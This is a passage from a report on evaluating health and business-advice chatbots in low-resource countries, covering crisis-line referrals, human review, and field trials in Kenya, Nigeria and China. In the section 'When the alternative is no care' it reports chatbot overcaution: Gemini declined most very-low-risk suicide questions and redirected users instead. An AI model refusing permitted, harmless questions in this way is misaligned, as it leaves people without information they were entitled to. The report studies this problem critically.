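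| Tanzania, AI result and counselling at once | 35.9% | 334 |
| Rwanda, result after 3–5 days | 39.6% | 369 |
| Rwanda, result at once | 51.5% | 479 |
| Thailand, AI with specialist review and reminders | 89.1% | 830 |

Higher attendance helps only if there are enough doctors. Thailand has about 22,500 people with diabetes for each of its 200 retinal specialists. If the country screened them all every year and referred 31.5%, the rate in the nine-site Thai study, each specialist would receive about 7,100 referrals a year, or 28 per working day. General ophthalmologists could see many of these patients, but a programme that persuaded everyone to attend might only make patients wait longer.

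Emergency referrals have far less room for delay. Patients in Tanzania who attended after AI screening took 10.9 days on average to do so, which is quick for retinopathy but far too slow for chest pain. A chatbot's score for recognising emergencies doesn't measure whether the people it sends to an emergency department can get care in time. That depends on how far away the department is, whether there is transport at night and whether staff will treat a patient who cannot pay first.

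### Crisis lines

Mental-health evaluations often give a chatbot credit for mentioning a crisis line, a phone or text service for people who are thinking of suicide or are in acute distress. The scoring guide in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counts providing crisis line numbers as a protective response. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts even a passing remark that the US crisis line, 988, is always available as a referral, though it also records how specific and urgent each referral is. These rules are reasonable for describing replies, but they don't measure whether the user could reach anyone.

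The number may also be for the wrong country. The instructions for replying to users at elevated risk in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tell a model to mention 988 and the US emergency number, 911. Those numbers don't help a user in Warsaw. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots with messages from a simulated user in a suicidal crisis. According to Scienceline, they rated none of the responses adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, co-author Wojciech Pichowicz explains that most of the chatbots gave US numbers at first, and only just over half gave the right one even once they had the user's location. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes the same problem in experiments run outside the United States, and warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress.

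Better scoring can fix some of this. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) reserves its top marks for replies that include accurate local crisis lines and explain how to reach them. Developers can also look up the number from the user's location, though a country with no crisis line has no number to find. Even when the number is correct, the call may go unanswered. In an invented example, a chatbot gives the right number 90% of the time, the line is open half the time, and staff answer 60% of calls made while it is open. If users call at random times, only 27% of them will reach someone (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6), but a test that checks only the number would score the chatbot at 90%.

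A user with no crisis line to call depends on the rest of the reply, which is often weaker. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models against criteria written by clinicians. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content and 70.3% of those on practical resources, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. A model that scores well where a crisis line can take over may be much less useful where the conversation is the only help available. *Between Help and Harm* recommends that chatbots ask whether the person has a crisis plan and give step-by-step guidance for the next hour or day. Chatbots can also encourage the user to stay near someone they trust, if they have someone like that.

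Even encouragement to seek help is often vague. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged people to seek professional help in every response, but they gave specific resources such as hotline numbers much less often. Users can follow that advice in a large city, where they can look up a therapist, but not in a district that has none.

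### A person who checks the result

Developers often describe a system as safe because a person makes the final decision. That person can catch the software's mistakes when they are a retina specialist, as in the Thai attendance trial. The specialist disagreed with 72 of the software's 201 referrals, so up to 72 people might have made an unnecessary trip without the review. The specialist also examined the photographs of the 444 patients the software had cleared and found five who needed a referral.

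Finding each of those five missed cases meant reviewing about 89 cleared patients. At two minutes per patient (an invented figure), that is about three hours of a specialist's time per missed case. A programme short of specialists therefore has a reason to check only the referrals, which can remove false alarms but can't find missed cases.

The effect of a human check also depends on which decisions the checker can change. Suppose the software recognises 91.4% of sick patients and the specialist 84.8%, as in the nine-site Thai study, and their errors are independent. If the specialist can only cancel referrals, both have to recognise a sick patient, and the combined sensitivity falls to 78% (0.914 × 0.848). If the specialist can only add referrals, either of them is enough, and it rises to 99%. With a less skilled checker who recognises 74% of cases, as Thailand's ordinary graders did for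 a somewhat milder range of disease, the figures would be 68% and 98%. In practice some cases are difficult for both the software and the person, so the true loss and gain would be smaller. But an unskilled checker who can cancel referrals could still make a good system considerably worse.

The person checking the AI's answer also needs time and a reason to disagree. The Thai nurses who photographed dozens of patients an hour had neither the training nor the time to grade the retina themselves, and India's ASHA health workers tended to accept AI answers even when they were wrong. Staff like these may add little protection against a plausible mistake. An evaluator who wants to treat their check as a safeguard would have to slip wrong results into their work at its normal pace and count how many they catch.

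Local knowledge can matter more than technical training. Brian Gillo, writing for the Global Center on AI Governance, imagines a loan officer at a rural cooperative in Kenya whose AI system rates a farmer as high-risk, largely because his family has no formal title to its land. She knows him, looks at his mobile payments and repayment history, and approves the loan. Her override depends on having other information, enough time to read it and permission to overrule the score. A new employee with a queue of applicants and a manager who expects her to follow the system would have none of these, although a description of the system would still mention a human decision-maker.

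### Reporting a mistake

When a mistake gets past every check, someone has to notice it, connect it with the AI, and report it to a person who can act. Mistakes are especially hard to notice in screening. Diabetic retinopathy usually causes no symptoms early on, so the five Thai patients whom the software wrongly cleared might not have learned of the mistake until their sight began to fail. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one in five people harmed notices the error, and one in ten of those reports it, a service that harms 500 people receives ten complaints.

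It may also be unclear who should receive the complaint. A medical chatbot built like TheTeacher.AI, with an OpenAI model behind a WhatsApp contact, would involve a model developer, a messaging company, a local operator and perhaps a clinic that recommended it. The operator could change its instructions to the model, but only the developer could retrain it, and the developer might have no office in the user's country. To establish whose fault the answer was and win compensation, an injured user would probably need expert help and a record of the conversation, which somebody may already have deleted if the phone is shared.

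A regulator with enough staff and legal authority can demand companies' records and order them to fix or withdraw a product. Where it lacks either, a developer's promise to cooperate with the authorities offers users little protection. Buyers could do some of the regulator's work. Gillo argues that governments and development organisations should ask for evidence from comparable deployments before they buy an AI system, and should treat staff overrides as information about where it fails. They could also write a complaints contact and a deadline for corrections into the contract. These steps would not help people who use an ordinary consumer chatbot, because no local organisation has signed a contract for it.

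After someone finds a fault, the clinic still has to contact the people affected. The 31 people whom the Punjab team couldn't reach had wrong numbers on file, phones that were off or similar problems. The team couldn't interview three others because a family member had the phone. A clinic that discovered an error in its screening software would have the same difficulty reaching people, and probably more difficulty after several years.

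### When the alternative is no care

Where there is no doctor, the fair comparison for an AI system is with what people would do without it, which may be nothing, or buying tablets from an unlicensed seller. By this standard, a cautious reply that only tells someone to see a doctor can do more harm than an imperfect answer, so scarce help is not always a reason for the system to do less. In the Tanzanian trial, just over a third of the people who needed a specialist attended within eight weeks of AI screening. That is far short of a perfect referral system, but nearly twice the attendance that the existing service achieved.

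Chatbots can be too cautious. In a 2025 study of questions about suicide, Gemini directly answered only 25% of the questions that clinicians rated very low-risk, such as requests for statistics, while ChatGPT and Claude answered all of them, PsyPost reports. When the chatbots declined, they generally suggested a friend, a professional or a hotline. One of the researchers, McBain, thought Google might have "gone overboard", according to The Standard. All three chatbots also refused to answer the very high-risk questions directly. They should still refuse where there is no hotline, because a direct answer could help someone to die.

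For ordinary medical questions, the choice depends on how many people can reach care and how bad the mistakes are. Let r be the share of users who would get effective care if the chatbot only told them to see a doctor. Let c be the share whom a full answer would help, h the share whom it would harm, and k the number of people helped that would make up for one person harmed. Only referring people is better when:

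r > c − k × h

Suppose a full answer helps 60% of users and harms 10%. If one harm counts as much as one benefit, referral alone is better only where more than 50% of users can get care. If one harm counts as much as five benefits, the threshold falls to 10%. At six or more, referral alone is never worse, even where almost no one can reach a doctor. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about what the chatbot should do, because they weigh a preventable death against many small improvements differently. The formula also assumes that the chatbot must either answer or refer, but it can explain both what to do now and when to travel for care. That is usually the better reply, as long as the explanation doesn't persuade someone who could have reached a clinic to stay at home.

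Comparing a chatbot with no care can also overstate its benefit, because few places have no help at all. A village may have a community health worker, a trained midwife or a competent pharmacist, and a chatbot that draws people away from them could do harm even if it is better than no care. An official might also use the chatbot as a reason to postpone hiring a nurse. And access to a doctor can depend on the illness, since a family that cannot afford to travel for a rash may find the money for a child who is struggling to breathe.

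A trial could settle much of the argument. Researchers would first find out what people in an area do when they fall ill. They would then randomly assign people to a chatbot that mainly refers them to care, a chatbot that answers as fully as it can and also refers them, or their usual sources of help. Researchers would need to measure whether people reached care, what treatment they took and whether they became seriously ill, and report results separately for people near a clinic and far from one.

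If serious harm affected 1% of people in one group and 0.5% in another, such a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people to compare results by distance from a clinic. If full answers reduced serious harm in remote villages but increased it near clinics, the same reply would not be the safer choice in both places.

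## Do better answers lead to better outcomes in the field?

A correct answer from an AI model can improve a patient's health only if somebody acts on it and the action affects the illness. Researchers have recently tested whether this happens by using language models in clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and China. The models often improved clinicians' notes or patients' opinions of their care, but researchers have found it much harder to show that patients recovered better.

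The largest studies took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries, so clinical officers often make difficult decisions without a senior colleague to ask.

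### Fewer errors in the records

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the electronic patient record. When a clinical officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. The officer can choose whether to open a yellow alert, but must read and acknowledge a red alert, which means a possible danger to the patient, before continuing. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

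Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the 106 clinicians had the AI tool. Independent physicians then checked visit records for errors. The last column of the table follows from the column before it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Fall in percentage points |
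|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 7.2 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it, a difference of about 7 percentage points. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of half a point that could be due to chance. Many of the errors probably did little harm, because most people with a cold recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 Penda visits a year, but far fewer patients than that would notice a difference.

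The reviewers also saw only the records, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones, for example by showing a red alert when they leave out the patient's vital signs. History-taking errors fell the most, but a reviewer cannot tell whether an officer never asked a question or asked it and didn't write it down. The benefit looked larger when language models did the reviewing. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, compared with 13% with physicians.

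### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in.

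The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same unresolved problem, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers gave an estimated odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the adjusted result suggests a benefit, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group.

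### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The researchers randomised officers over the whole network, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool works.

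In an invented example, clinic A has a high failure rate and mostly AI-assisted officers, while clinic B has a low failure rate and mostly unassisted ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but when the clinics are combined, the failure rate is 50% higher with AI than without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing officers within the same clinic avoids the problem, and the adjusted analysis does roughly this. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, whatever tools they use.

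The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the researchers' main analysis. Their estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16, but these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. Because each clinic had few failures, the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards the overall average.

### Why a modest benefit is still possible

Only 196 patients in the main analysis had a treatment failure, so chance could easily have shifted the result. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure with AI to 8% higher odds. The best estimate is that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, but it might prevent 13 or cause one.

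Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, because the interval excludes an odds ratio of 0.5. Under their assumptions about how much results vary between officers, a trial would need about 32,000 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%, and a trial would need about 128,000 patients to detect the change reliably.

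Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer. In the analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were admitted or died, and simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. The independent reviewers did not attribute any serious event to the tool, but a trial of this size cannot rule out rare harms.

### What officers did with the advice

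The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated about 92% safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly) and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified decisions involved ignoring some or all of it. If the panel was right, the trial mostly tested a tool that officers overruled too often, and getting officers to follow good advice might achieve more than improving the model.

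The officers may sometimes have had good reasons that the panel could not see. A patient might have refused a test, been unable to pay for it or mentioned something the officer did not record. The panel and the model both worked from written information, so they could easily agree with each other while missing the same things. A study in Nigeria tested for this kind of problem by having a second clinician examine each patient.

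### The same plans, judged by two sets of doctors

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two private clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards, the physician compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without being told which one had AI help. Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first in the early weeks, so the researchers used only later patients for this comparison.

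After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and had made an error in 0.5%.

The physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in about 64% of the unassisted plans, and AI help reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that omitted a necessary medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

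Academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. They had more training than the on-site physicians but had not met the patients. The table compares how often each group of doctors found an error in these patients' plans.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors reading the notes | 63% | 48% | −16 points |
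| Physicians who examined the patients | 93% | 90% | −4 points |

The researchers chose these 59 patients because the physicians had rated the unassisted plan as especially harmful or had rated the two versions very differently, so the percentages do not describe ordinary patients. The academics saw an improvement about 12 points larger than the physicians did, but this difference is uncertain because its margin of error is about 13 points if the two sets of ratings are independent. The physicians' ratings of the larger group, about 450 patients, are firmer evidence that, in their judgment, AI help made little difference to the plans.

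Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics valued this more than the physicians did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks. The physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the tablets or thought that the problem they had come in with mattered more.

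### What the laboratory tests found

The Kano researchers used laboratory tests to assess the health workers' plans without relying on any doctor's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and checked whether following the plans would have meant testing and treating the right people.

Health workers ordered far too many malaria tests. They wanted to test 54% of patients, while the physicians tested 24% and only 2.6% had malaria. With AI help, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Dropping that last test went against the model's advice, which was to confirm a positive result before treating the patient. The health worker removed the test but kept the malaria medicine.

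AI help also led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. Anaemia was present in 3.7% of the patients they added, compared with 10.9% of all patients in the anaemia analysis, so the AI help led them to test the wrong people. Of the added urinary tests, 6.7% were positive, compared with 4.2% if everyone with symptoms had been tested, but one positive result is too few to tell whether the AI help improved the choice of patients. AI help did not significantly increase the number of cases found or reduce the number of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions.

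### When the notes improve but the care does not

A proxy outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the result that matters. Reviewers' ratings of notes are a common proxy for the quality of care, and usually a sensible one, because clinicians who examine patients carefully probably tend to write careful notes too. But a tool that prompts clinicians to write more, or supplies text for them to copy, can improve the notes without changing the care.

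Suppose clinicians explain warning signs to 70% of patients but record only 60% of those explanations. A reviewer will find an explanation in 42% of records (0.7 × 0.6). If an AI tool reminds clinicians to write explanations down and they record 80% of them, the figure rises to 56%. That is an increase of a third, although the share of patients who receive an explanation is still 70%.

Something like this may have happened in the Penda trial. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes highly when the officer had AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. AI Consult's interface let officers copy its suggestions into the record. But among patients with a fever, 42% were correctly given or not given antibiotics with AI, compared with 46% without. New diagnoses of high blood pressure did not increase either. These comparisons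 cover too few cases to rule out a benefit, but neither shows a clear improvement like the one in the notes.

Users' opinions are an even weaker proxy for outcomes. In the 2025 Penda study, every clinician who answered the survey said AI Consult had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. In Kano, health workers almost never noticed an error, although about 35% of the model's suggestions would have moved their plan further from the physician's. Patients in the Penda trial rated their visits the same with and without AI. They never saw the tool, and their consultations lasted about 11 minutes either way, so they had little reason to notice it.

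The Kano physicians' ratings are also a proxy. No patient received treatment based on the health workers' plans, so nobody knows which version would have led to a better recovery. Even the Penda trial's 14-day outcome can miss long-term benefits. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so a tool that was very good at getting patients treated could do a lot of good without changing that outcome. The Kano physicians may have been recognising a real benefit of this kind, but their preference for the AI-assisted plans is weak evidence for it, because the benefit also depends on patients taking the treatment for years.

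### Shorter consultations in Chinese hospitals

Other trials have found clear benefits from AI, but mostly in outcomes other than health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two busy hospitals in western China. Patients there often see a specialist without first seeing a general practitioner. PreA interviewed patients on a phone for about three and a half minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

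The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to one of three groups before they saw a specialist: using PreA alone, using it with help from staff, or usual care. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for those in usual care. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the usual ones, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%.

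Patients rated communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5 when they had used the PreA chatbot and 3.44 when they had not. They knew whether they had used it, which may have influenced their ratings. Specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 for coordinating care and the usual reports at 1.73. But the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary of the patient's problem would have scored higher.

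The time saving is more convincing, because a shorter queue is itself a benefit to a crowded hospital. Specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for matched colleagues who did not, although the researchers did not randomise the specialists. The trial also supports the assumption that patients can use the chatbot on their own, because those who had help from staff got no better results. About 15% of participants had at most a primary school education, and the time saving held across education levels. But everyone in the trial had to be able to communicate through a mobile phone.

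Tao and colleagues did not measure patients' health afterwards, so whether patients got better care in the shorter time is unknown. They detected no difference between the specialists' notes in the three groups, which is some reassurance that the chatbot was not making the decisions. However, many notes were missing or incomplete, and consultations of different quality can produce similar notes.

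### Teaching people to use a chatbot

The same research group tested another chatbot, P&P Care, for people at home. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Both groups in the trial used the chatbot, but one group first had access to videos, each no longer than 30 seconds, on topics such as how to begin and end a conversation. The trial therefore tested the value of the videos and could not show whether the chatbot was better than no chatbot.

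Reviewers read the conversations without knowing which group each person was in, and scored how well the person understood their own health needs. Scores averaged 2.95 in the video group and 2.34 in the other. This is good evidence that how people use a chatbot depends partly on training, so an evaluation of untrained users may understate how much the same model could help them if they were trained. But the score is another proxy. Conversations in the video group were about 22% longer, so reviewers had more chances to find signs of understanding, and people's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed between the groups (3.79 and 3.72).

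The benefit was smaller in rural areas (0.53 points) than in cities (0.73 points). The assumption of a reliable network had also failed in an early pilot, when only four of ten people in mountainous areas completed their consultation. The team then added features such as offline storage and reduced the chatbot's data use. In the main trial, only 31 people dropped out because of network problems, at similar rates in rural and urban areas.

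Li and colleagues also compared the conversations with 110 recordings of ordinary clinic consultations. Reviewers scored the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.13 and the clinicians' at 2.86. The comparison was not randomised, and it favoured the chatbot because the chatbot works entirely in words. Clinicians physically examined the patient in 39% of the recorded visits, for instance by listening to the chest, and a transcript captures little of what they learned.

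### Business advice in Kenya

A trial that measured sales and profits found that the same AI tool helped some business owners and harmed others. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023 and gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp. Owners asked it questions such as how to refuse credit politely or win back customers from a competitor.

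The adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that were performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those above it may have done more than 15% better. With equal numbers in each group, these effects average to a gain of about 2.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the adviser did very little, when it may have hurt half of the businesses. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain, which could still be due to chance.

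The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. The researchers illustrate this with generic advice to cut prices, which can reduce profits, and a more specific idea, such as renting out new gaming accessories, which can raise them. A benchmark that scored the adviser's answers would have given both groups similar scores.

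This fits Kentaro Toyama's argument that technology amplifies people's existing abilities, but the pattern does not always hold. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reviews other experiments and reports that AI often helps weaker performers more when people do similar jobs. An employee answering customers' questions can usually accept a good draft as is, whereas a shop owner has to decide which of many plausible ideas suits the shop. The Kenyan participants were young (26 on average), and about half had completed college, so the effect could differ among older or less educated owners.

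### Where the benefit was lost

The business owners and the Kano health workers both received a mixture of good and bad advice and had to choose which to follow. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The model advising the health workers made an average of 1.98 suggestions per patient that would do so and 1.32 that would move the plan further away. Health workers followed about 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they chose hardly better than at random.

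Another possible explanation is that the health workers had not recorded enough about the patient for the model to give good advice. The Kano researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made about 1.25 suggestions per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Better information would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem. These comparisons assume that the physician's plan is correct, which it will not always be.

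At Penda the problem seems to have been the opposite, with officers rejecting advice that a panel judged mostly good after reading the records. In Kano, people who read records judged the AI more favourably than people who examined the patients, so the two studies may differ less in the quality of the advice than in how they measured it. If a physician had examined each Penda patient, some of the decisions that the panel considered unjustified might have turned out to be reasonable.

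The Penda trial cannot settle this, because the researchers randomised access to the tool, not whether officers followed its advice. Comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with those whose officers did not would be misleading, since officers may find advice easier to follow in simple cases. Three explanations fit the results: officers ignored too much good advice, the advice would not have changed what happened within 14 days, or the advice prevented some failures but too few for the trial to detect. Randomly requiring some officers to give a reason for overruling a red alert would help distinguish these explanations. If those officers followed more advice and their patients had fewer failures, the first explanation would gain support.

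Raman and colleagues would call most of these outcome assumptions, since they concern what people do with an answer and what happens next. The problem affects trained staff as well as the British laypeople Bean and colleagues studied. Clinicians know much more medicine than those laypeople, but they have less time to consider each suggestion and more reason to trust their own judgement.

### Clinics less well equipped than Penda

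Penda is an unusually good place to introduce an AI tool. Its clinics are urban and private, and have used electronic records since 2017. Managers audit clinicians' work and give feedback. An earlier system of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. When Penda introduced AI Consult, its staff spent months adjusting the alerts and encouraging clinicians to use them. The benefits in the 2025 study grew after this encouragement began.

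Agweyu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the tool might help more in weaker clinics, where there are more mistakes to prevent, but these clinics may also be less able to act on its advice. AI Consult can't read paper records, and a correct prescription is of little use if the pharmacy has run out of the drug. Suppose a weaker clinic has twice as many preventable failures as Penda, but its connection works for only half of its visits and it can provide the recommended treatment in half of those. The tool would then prevent half as many failures per patient as at Penda (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If both rates were 80%, it would prevent about 28% more than at Penda. The gain from the mathematics tutor Rori in Ghana likewise came in schools that supplied phones and set aside time for using it.

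The trial also left out some of the patients for whom a mistake could matter most. It excluded people who needed emergency treatment and people the researchers could not contact afterwards, which probably ruled out many without a phone. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, but this does not include the computers, record system and support staff, which a public clinic without them would have to pay for first.

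Oversight would also differ. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so during the trial the main protection came from Penda's own managers, ethics committees and an independent safety board. A clinic that bought a similar tool after the trial would have no safety board, and its managers might not have time to check the alerts. Penda's results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the tool would be there, even if the model and its advice were the same.

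## How can an evaluation state and test its assumptions?

A clinic manager who reads the Penda results has to work out which of Penda's advantages the AI tool depended on, and which of those her own clinic lacks. Anyone applying a benchmark score to a new setting has the same problem. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have evaluators write down their assumptions and test the most important ones before a full launch. Medicine has used many of these tests for years, but the forms for recording assumptions are new, and there is little evidence yet that they improve decisions.

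### Cards for recording assumptions

Raman and colleagues propose a short form, the BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designer fills in the first part once, with facts about how the test works, and doesn't have to predict where people will use the model. Someone considering the model for a particular setting then adds whether each fact also holds there. The table is a shortened version of the card that Raman and colleagues filled in for the British trial of medical chatbots.

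| Question | Designer's answer | Does this hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Seven physicians | No, patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the facts needed? | Yes | Partly, because patients may leave facts out |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | No, it is a conversation |
| Does the model's answer count as the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
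| What does the test measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result depends on what users do |

The card is the starting point for a procedure called staged evaluation, which has five steps:

1. Compare the card with the place where people will use the model.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as real users' questions.
3. Measure how far performance falls on those data, and improve the model until the fall is acceptably small.
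4. Rank the outcome assumptions, using local knowledge and earlier studies.
5. Test the most important ones that earlier studies have not settled, with a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

A developer who finds a broken assumption can sometimes change the service instead of the model. For example, if patients forget the chatbot's advice, reminders might help them follow it.

Raman and colleagues argue that the early steps are practical because they need only a few samples from the setting where the model will be used. But small samples can miss a large drop in performance. If a model handles 40 of 50 real conversations well, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

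The card's sixth question is about intended use. The six questions also leave out language, network connections, phones and nearby care. Pant and colleagues cover more of these in a one-page card for the whole system, aimed at donors, policy reviewers and the committees that buy AI systems. Its deployment profile lists the intended languages, places, devices, network and operators. The developer then reports results under normal conditions and under stress, the worst result for any group or site, and what happens when the system fails. The card ends with the status of the evidence, from "lab only" to "multisite validated", and a recommendation, from "not ready" to "scale candidate".

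Pant and colleagues want developers to report separately on the components, the whole task and the effect of difficult conditions. For a voice service, the developer would measure the recogniser's word error rate, the share of users who complete their task and how often people have to repeat themselves, then measure them again with conditions such as noise and lost data. Their card covers equipment and language better than a BenchmarkCard does, but it has no entry for whether users follow the advice or benefit from it, so an evaluator would do best to use both cards together.

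Neither card explains how to find out what matters locally, but *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure. A team interviews people who will choose the system, use it or live with its effects, and reads the organisation's documents. It turns each concern into a construct, a precise description of something to observe, and lists indicators for it. The team then writes down how the system could cause each effect, and notes which questions it can answer from the model's output and which require watching people at work. It collects this in a document called a Context Brief.

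Holmes and colleagues give the example of a public rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. A ranking can influence recruiters just by putting some applications at the top of the screen, and a test of its accuracy would not measure this effect. One indicator of it might be how often recruiters shortlist someone from outside the top ten. The example illustrates the procedure but does not test whether it leads to better choices. Language models can help by summarising documents, but Holmes and colleagues think learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people.

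### Four levels of evaluation

Charities and funders have mostly adopted a different scheme. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues, April 2025) divides evaluation into four levels: the model, the product, the user and the impact. It advises funders to ask for model results before paying for an impact study, because an unreliable model is unlikely to help anyone.

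They illustrate the model level with an AI helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators score its replies for relevance, empathy and completeness. One woman writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and can't see properly. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The AI offers to connect her to a trained nurse. Its reply scores 14 out of 15, and would score the same if no nurse were on duty.

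The Center for Global Development, a think tank, produced the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) with 30 experts. The playbook sets a minimum for each level. The table compares these minimums with results for FarmerChat, Digital Green's farm-advice service, from the think tank's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*.

| Level | Main question | Minimum evaluation | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|
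| Model | Does the system work as intended? | 30–50 test items, expert review and a pass mark | Further training raised recall on one crop benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
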